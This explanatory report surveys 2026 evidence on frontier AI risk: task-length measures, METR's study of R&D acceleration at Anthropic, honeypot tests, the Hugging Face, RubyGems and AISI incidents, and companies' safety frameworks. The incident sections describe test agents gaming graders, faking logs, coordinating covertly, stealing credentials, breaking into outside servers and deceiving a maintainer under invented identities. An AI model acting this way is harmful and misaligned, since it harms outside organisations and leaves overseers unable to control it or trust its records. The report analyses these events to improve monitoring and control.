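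An agent that successfully copies itself is still far from escaping. Kimi-K2, one of the models in the lab's report, has a trillion parameters, which would take up about a terabyte at one byte each. A runaway copy would therefore need a cluster of expensive machines and a way to pay for them without attracting attention. An agent built on a closed model would first have to steal its own weights. An agent built on an open-weight model wouldn't need to, but anyone can already download those weights, so one more copy matters only if it does something its owner doesn't want.

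An agent's behavior can also change through its memory and tools while its weights stay the same. For example, an agent that handles complaints might note that closing a case quickly earned a high score, and later close cases without solving them. The lab found that this kind of reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the work the score is meant to measure) and the reuse of unsafe tools both persisted at "non-negligible" levels. Safety reminders and extra rules in the agent's instructions gave only superficial protection.

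The lab also watched agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could absorb what other agents posted. This did not seem to make them less safe. But when 1% to 5% of their training data was flawed, models became dishonest in unrelated areas, and reducing the share of bad examples improved their honesty only slightly. A test before release therefore measures an agent only as it is at release, and a company that lets agents build up memories or retrains them on new data has to test them again.

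### How long a task a model can finish

An escaped model would have to find computers, hide and stay online for weeks, so the length of task a model can finish is a useful general measure of its capability. METR's version, called the time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model many tasks that people have also done and measuring each task's length by how long it took a skilled person.

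METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months in its original data from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The horizon grows slightly more than threefold in a year at the older pace and about tenfold at the newer pace.

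These figures are least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most here. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The best models had also begun to solve nearly every task in the set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's newer tasks are partly a response to this problem.

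The horizon also describes some kinds of work much better than others. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can complete a day-long software task may still be poor at choosing a plan without feedback on whether the plan is working.

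A 27-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length. If an escape required five such tasks, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the attempt would succeed about 3% of the time. That is a low rate for one agent, but a company may run thousands of copies. Most failed attempts would give people a warning if they were watching.

### METR's study of Anthropic

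The most detailed outside evidence on research acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

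METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
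| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over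 the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help Anthropic's researchers would need for progress to double. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, without having seen the redacted evidence. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the quality of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its usual pace, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
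2. Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which pushes the figure higher. Cotra's rough guess is ten.

Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve. This agreement is weak support for the calculation, because the result depends heavily on the second step. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the same calculation would give about three to five before the final adjustment.

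In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

This account fits the public scores well, and METR also thought that causes other than AI assistance had probably contributed in late 2025. Both accounts could be right if reasoning training started the acceleration and AI assistance has sustained it. A one-off gain from reasoning training should increase the pace only once, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make progress speed up again. METR saw further evidence that could help settle this, but readers cannot judge it because Anthropic redacted most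 of what METR found most informative.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-driven research that doubles the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under twofold, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

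On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

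Acting on expected progress makes sense for a threshold meant as a warning. If the pace of progress has doubled, a safety team that waits six months for proof loses what used to be a year of preparation time. But a forecast is easier to adjust than a test score, so a company that wanted to avoid new duties could predict a slowdown.

### Why benchmarks are not enough

A benchmark score shows what a finished model can do, but Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast the company is progressing and why. Evaluators therefore also need to know how much compute the company used, how many people it employed and what work it gave to AI. Most of this information is available only to the company.

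It also has models that nobody else can test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. The acceleration was much clearer in internal models. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach full marks, because faster improvement no longer produces much higher scores.

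Experiments outside the companies have become less reliable. METR has compared how quickly software developers work with and without AI, but some developers and tasks are now missing from the comparison, mainly because developers expect AI to help so much. METR (2026) concluded that its estimate of the speedup from AI was probably too low and that it was likely missing the people who use AI most. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part.

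Company data can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. According to The Decoder, Anthropic conceded that this figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Programmers who produce more code may spend more time checking it, or write programs that nobody would have bothered with before. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate of the gain in output was fourfold, and Anthropic thought even that was somewhat high.

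METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report. It found the staff survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests.

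An outside evaluator with access to internal data can correct some of these errors, as METR did, but the company still controls the access. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold material that could help rival developers. METR had not yet reached a conclusion when Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let lawmakers examine the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

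### Honeypot tests

A honeypot is a tempting target that testers set up to see whether a model will misbehave. After its agents broke into Hugging Face while running the ExploitGym cyber benchmark, OpenAI built a honeypot test from the benchmark's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the prohibited targets in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in none and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

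The percentages, including the 56% for Sol, apply only to the test and do not measure how often a model attacks other systems in ordinary work. The testers had told Sol to develop exploits and given it problems that were very hard or impossible, while the usual protections monitored its actions without blocking them. These conditions let the testers see a difference between two models in far fewer runs than ordinary use would require.

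Another OpenAI test begins just after an automatic reviewer rejects a command from an agent doing office work. The agent can stop or look for a safer way to do the job, but it fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a badly configured setting to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. This test may be more relevant to everyday use than the hacking test, because agents often run into limits on what they may do and few work on exploits.

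OpenAI strengthened its alignment training after the Hugging Face incident, then tested Astra on an imitation of that incident. Astra's clean result is therefore good evidence that it avoids this kind of misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about kinds OpenAI did not have in mind. As a broader check, OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than a fall from 56% to zero.

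### What a clean result can prove

If a model never misbehaves in 300 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 1%. A model with a 1% rate has a 0.99 chance of behaving well in each run. If the runs are independent, its chance of behaving well in all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher rates would make a clean result even less likely, so 1% is roughly the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence.

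As a shortcut, testers can divide three by the number of clean runs.

| Runs with no misbehaviour | Highest rate still allowed at 95% confidence | Bad acts that rate would produce in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

The last column gives upper limits. The true rate may be zero, but testing cannot show that, and a few hundred runs could not rule out frequent misbehaviour by a model that handles millions of tasks a day. How much this matters depends on the act. A thousand cases of an agent falsely claiming to have checked a spreadsheet would be a nuisance, but a single successful theft of the model's weights could be impossible to reverse.

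The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If testers repeat ten scenarios 30 times each, they have 300 runs but only ten situations, and they learn little about an eleventh. Running 300 different scenarios once each would usually be better, but writing that many convincing ones is slow. Testers can also look for the conditions under which a model is most likely to misbehave, as OpenAI did with its impossible hacking tasks. If the model behaves well under those conditions, that is more reassuring than good behavior in the same number of runs on easy tasks.

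Repeating a test does not help if the model recognises it. A model that behaves well only when it believes it is being observed could pass three million trials and still misbehave in use. In capability tests, a model that recognises the test can instead sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Drawing tasks from real work, as OpenAI did with its 54,000 coding tasks, reduces this problem by making tests more realistic. Developers can also compare a model's behaviour in tests and in use. An unexplained difference would suggest that the model had recognised the tests. Its written reasoning can help explain such a difference, but OpenAI's findings on Astra suggest that this reasoning is becoming less reliable.

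## The loss-of-control incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. This is the best documented of several incidents that year in which agents went beyond a test and acted against real companies or people. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

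METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read in the time available, so they gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out, and it found that Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

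### The task and the missing safeguards

The agents were working on the ExploitGym benchmark, in which a model must retrieve a hidden "flag" to prove that it has broken into a program. They were instructed to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and the internet. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on Sol.

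Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's set had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability, which is normal in this kind of test. The agents also ran without the standard instructions and automatic reviewer that customers' agents have, and OpenAI was not monitoring their written reasoning. The lack of monitoring is harder to justify than the lack of filters, because monitoring without intervening does not lower a model's score.

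### From cheating to an attack

Agents stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that OpenAI used to supply them with software. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks, but some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would also check whether they had used the right flaw. They spent days trying to fool this grader, which OpenAI's version did not have.

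This search led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part.

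The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew they had gone too far. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but added that it still had a goal to reach. Another stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure, then continued when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left. Some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

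The agents also cooperated in ways that did not help them individually. Some sought out agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help "peers", and OpenAI thinks the agents' unauthorised communication came from training in which they had been right to collaborate.

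At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% managed to fake some entries. Every fake that METR found was a small experiment. In every case METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated grader and wrote openly about doing so. That is less alarming than trying to deceive people, but the same technique could also be used for that.

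### Harm and discovery

According to the technical report OpenAI published with its summary, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They copied some private data to public pages and changed the code in one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's product. Hugging Face states in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it replaced the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

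Hugging Face discovered the attack first. It locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own research systems, which agents had also been attacking. OpenAI linked the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement a day later. Its agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers eight days before the alert.

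There had been earlier warnings:

- On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents overloaded the internal software service and it failed. OpenAI repaired it, wiping the message board in the process, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

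The leaders who handled the July failure did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. A new message board appeared the day after the tests resumed.

### Other agents, other companies

OpenAI's agents had attacked another service two months earlier. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced more than 2,000 RubyGems uploads on 11 and 12 May to agents that they believed were OpenAI's. RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, stopped accepting new users for four days in response. The agents seem to have been collecting public documents from British local government websites. They also tried to steal users' access keys, but Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the agents succeeded.

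Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident and described the agents' tasks as benign. The tasks may well have been benign, but that does not make the agents' methods acceptable. Reuters also reports that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages while cheating on tests.

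In a blog post that shares its title with the investigation, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) asked why OpenAI had not contacted RubyGems sooner. Either the company could not find the attack in its own records, even after the other incidents, or it knew and said nothing. Willison thought both were bad. The first would be more worrying for safety, because a company that cannot find past incidents cannot say how common they are.

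Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber tests after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes what each model did:

- Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the system was real.
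- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available.
- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

The earliest of these cases dated from April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. Reuters reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a Meta model also hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up a test incorrectly.

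The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) incident was different because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise using seven models, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

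In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI could not tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it thought the maintainer was fictional too, the case is weaker evidence that it was willing to deceive people, although the risk to the maintainer was the same.

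AISI is unusual in giving the total number of runs, so readers can calculate a rate of about 8%. But most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so the rate is a poor guide to how often other agents would do the same.

### Did people lose control?

The Hugging Face incident meets some of the definitions of loss of control and fails others.

| Definition or level | Result | Reason |
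|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Partly met | The agents ignored the limits of their task, but OpenAI could stop them once it knew |
| International AI Safety Report 2025: no clear path to regaining control | Not met | OpenAI ended the tests and locked away the research model |
| Stix and colleagues' three degrees | Deviation, the mildest | The reported harm is far below $1.4 billion |
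| California's catastrophic risk | Conduct met, harm not met | The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but nobody died and the known damage is far below $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Governance Framework tiers | Between Tier 1 and Tier 2 | The agents tried to deceive a grader without prompting, but could not reliably hide from a monitor that read their reasoning |

The first row is the hardest to judge. OpenAI always had the technical ability to end the tests, but for eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, it did not know it needed to. Being able to turn a system off gives people little control if they don't know what it is doing. In AISI's incident, staff ended every run within an hour of an alert, so the failure was mainly one of direction.

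OpenAI's Governance Framework also covers autonomous acts that would be theft or extortion if a human committed them. Copying private files with other people's credentials is theft in the everyday sense, although a lawyer might call it unauthorised access. The incident probably fits this part of the definition better than the part about shutdown.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fitted the incident poorly. Below the Critical capability level, it requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, and it sets no threshold for long-range autonomy. An internal model never intended for release could therefore attack another company without first triggering a release review. OpenAI is rewriting the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

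The AI Kill Switch Act proposed in the US Congress may leave a similar gap. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would not require companies to report events that happen during structured testing.

### Alignment, security or both

Many AI safety researchers see the incidents mainly as a failure of alignment, and the training records support this view. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Anthropic's models behaved similarly, so the cause is unlikely to be one company's mistake.

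Impossible tasks only partly explain the misbehavior. AISI had accidentally led some agents to believe they could not solve the exercise within the rules, but others misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could also make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but it does not mean the tendency has gone. If a model attacked in half of all runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one attack in every 200 runs.

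Many security professionals blame the incidents on carelessness. OpenAI continued testing despite weeks of warnings, and it did not apply its existing monitors to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation after it knew what to look for. The agents also exploited previously unknown software flaws, so installing every available update would not have contained them.

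Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree with the security professionals that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that this is primarily a security problem. They also agree with the safety researchers that new research and policy are urgent, because controlling increasingly capable agents is an unsolved problem. They would put extra money into control (limiting and monitoring what agents can do) before alignment, and would make companies liable for their agents' actions. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

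The case for control is strong for this incident because known control methods would probably have stopped it. Alignment failures led the agents to try to cheat on a test, and security failures let that attempt become a break-in at another company. The security failures are easier to fix quickly. But monitoring depends partly on agents writing down what they intend. If later models reason without doing so, a company that has relied on monitoring will need models that behave well when unmonitored.

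Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. The evidence for this is mixed. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, but two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached had noticed nothing, and four months passed before anyone publicly connected OpenAI to the attack on RubyGems. People learned of these incidents before a catastrophe, but in several cases only because someone searched old records.

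### OpenAI's response

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all use and training of the research model by 25 July. It also paused all research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research systems and test them by attacking them. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company ran smaller experiments to gather evidence that the models were behaving as intended.

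Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety concerns. The company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. Its other reason was Astra's possible Critical rating for cyber.

OpenAI's new isolation rules assume that an agent will sometimes break through a barrier, and are designed so that breaking through one should not be enough for it to reach the internet or another internal network. OpenAI also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For Astra, the monitoring covers every use of the model with tools. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which may explain why a company would be tempted to leave some work unmonitored.

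OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour should be fast enough to interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which took most of a day to spread. Requiring staff to justify continuing may matter more than the speed. On 27 June, staff saw an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was a false alarm.

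OpenAI is also changing how it trains its agents. It now rewards them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. These changes directly address the causes of the July attack, but tests in unfamiliar situations are needed to show whether the agents have learned to apply these lessons generally.

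Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not announce a similar pause and said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic had suspended its cyber tests on 23 July and said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three breaches it found. OpenAI could make a similar claim about its public models, but at both companies the agents that attacked outsiders were running in tests without the safeguards used on public models.

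## How developers' frameworks compare

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all published frameworks before their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. A framework can fail because its rules are too weak or because the company does not follow them, so outsiders need to examine both what companies promise and how their models behave.

### What each framework covers

The table's entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI come from METR's December 2025 comparison, and those companies may have revised their frameworks since. The other entries describe the versions in force in 2026.

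| Framework | Cyber misuse | Manipulation | Loss of control | What triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Yes | No | AI self-improvement, with related abilities under study | High or Critical capability |
| OpenAI, Governance Framework | Yes | Yes, but no levels yet | Yes | Risk tiers and residual risk |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Yes | Exploratory | Misalignment and AI research | Tracked or Critical capability level |
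| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No, but a separate document covers it | No | Misaligned AI and automated research | A model's abilities and how heavily people rely on it |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | How far the model uniquely enables an attack scenario |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Advanced autonomy | Four levels, from low to critical |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Automated AI research | Critical capability |
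| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | Mainly benchmark scores |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yellow and red lines |

The twelve companies that METR compared did not include the French developer Mistral or any company from mainland China, so the table uses Shanghai AI Lab's framework as the closest Chinese counterpart.

The same label can mean different things at different companies. Suppose a model could help someone with no scientific training make a known chemical weapon. Microsoft would rate the model critical, because it greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled attacker. OpenAI would probably rate it only High, because the weapon is already known and a person still does the work. Meta would also ask whether the model uniquely enables the attack, so a model that offered no more help than existing tools might not cross its threshold.

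### Who decides, and who checks

The next table compares how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supervise their own decisions.

| Framework | Internal use | Who decides | Outside review | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Major internal agents, and all development of Critical models | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | May lower safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them |
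| OpenAI, Governance Framework | Some cases, where a model might get around oversight | As above, with the board of OpenAI Ireland overseeing EU risks | Optional | None stated |
| Google | High-risk internal uses, for misalignment | An internal governance body | Not among the required steps | May accept a release more easily if similar public models have few safeguards |
| Anthropic | Yes, including sabotage by models at work inside the company | Company leaders, with a Responsible Scaling Officer | Required for Risk Reports on "highly capable" models | Promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations only if it is confident that rivals do |

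The policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all depend partly on how competitors behave. OpenAI and Google may relax their safeguards if a competitor is careless, whereas Anthropic starts with a smaller set of promises and adds to them if its competitors do the same.

The rules on internal use are the hardest to interpret. If a model is rated High for cyber, the Preparedness Framework requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI does not define that phrase, so it's unclear whether a test that runs tens of thousands of agents, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, would count. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also found it unclear whether a High cyber rating is enough to trigger this requirement, or whether the model must also be able to act alone for long periods.

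Anthropic's requirement that at least one disinterested outside party review its Risk Reports should now apply. The requirement covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines using its threshold for automated research, and the company announced in November that it had met that threshold.

### Why OpenAI keeps two documents

OpenAI published the Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. According to OpenAI (2026), the document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations.

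Keeping the Preparedness Framework separate from the Governance Framework lets OpenAI set its own definitions. The law determines which models count, partly by the computing power used to train them, and how large a harm must be to count. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those limits, so it can cover a dangerous model that took relatively little computing power to train. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the Governance Framework, while the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must reassess the Governance Framework every year and commits to publishing its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

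Anthropic also puts legal duties in separate documents, so that its main policy can focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

California law lets the state fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework. OpenAI has named its Governance Framework as the one the law refers to, so breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework probably wouldn't lead to such a fine. This may also give a company in OpenAI's position an unwelcome incentive to put its most demanding promises in the document that regulators cannot enforce.

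OpenAI's Governance Framework, the legal document, can also limit what its voluntary Preparedness Framework allows. If a rival released a dangerous hacking model without safeguards, the Preparedness Framework might let OpenAI weaken its own safeguards. The Governance Framework has no such exception, so OpenAI would still have to keep the residual risk within acceptable levels.

### Checking and scoring the texts

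METR's *Common Elements* makes the simplest kind of comparison, checking each policy for nine elements and quoting the relevant passages. It found that nine of the twelve companies described conditions for halting a release and eight described conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI were among those that covered only releases.

This method is good for finding gaps, but it treats firm and vague promises alike. For example, xAI's policy counts as having thresholds, although the company says it "may utilize" them. The counts also go out of date. METR examined version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still listed cyber operations among its threats.

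*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the organisation SaferAI, goes further by scoring the same twelve companies. SaferAI drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored every framework from 0% to 100% on each. For each of the 780 scores, it published the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can challenge individual judgements.

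One criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive risk officer, who could object to a release that the rest of the company wanted for commercial reasons. Anthropic scored 75% because it was the only company to describe a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it fully. The median was 0%. The score reflects only what the framework contains, so a company could score well even if its officer is ignored. It could also score badly if its chief scientist regularly stops releases but the framework doesn't describe that role.

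Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

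The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy risk officers and audits from older industries, while measuring AI risk is still a new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero for looking for dangers not yet identified.

SaferAI's benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience, and different weights would produce different totals, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it is a third of the way to being safe. The ranking may also no longer hold, because SaferAI scored the texts before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. The study is more useful for showing a company which of its competitors' promises it could copy. At least one company has already made each of those promises, so the others would find it hard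 to argue that the promises are impractical.

### Testing the models instead

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares models rather than frameworks. It runs the same benchmarks on models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, but not manipulation. The platform rates both capability and safety, because a capable model is more worrying when its safeguards are weak.

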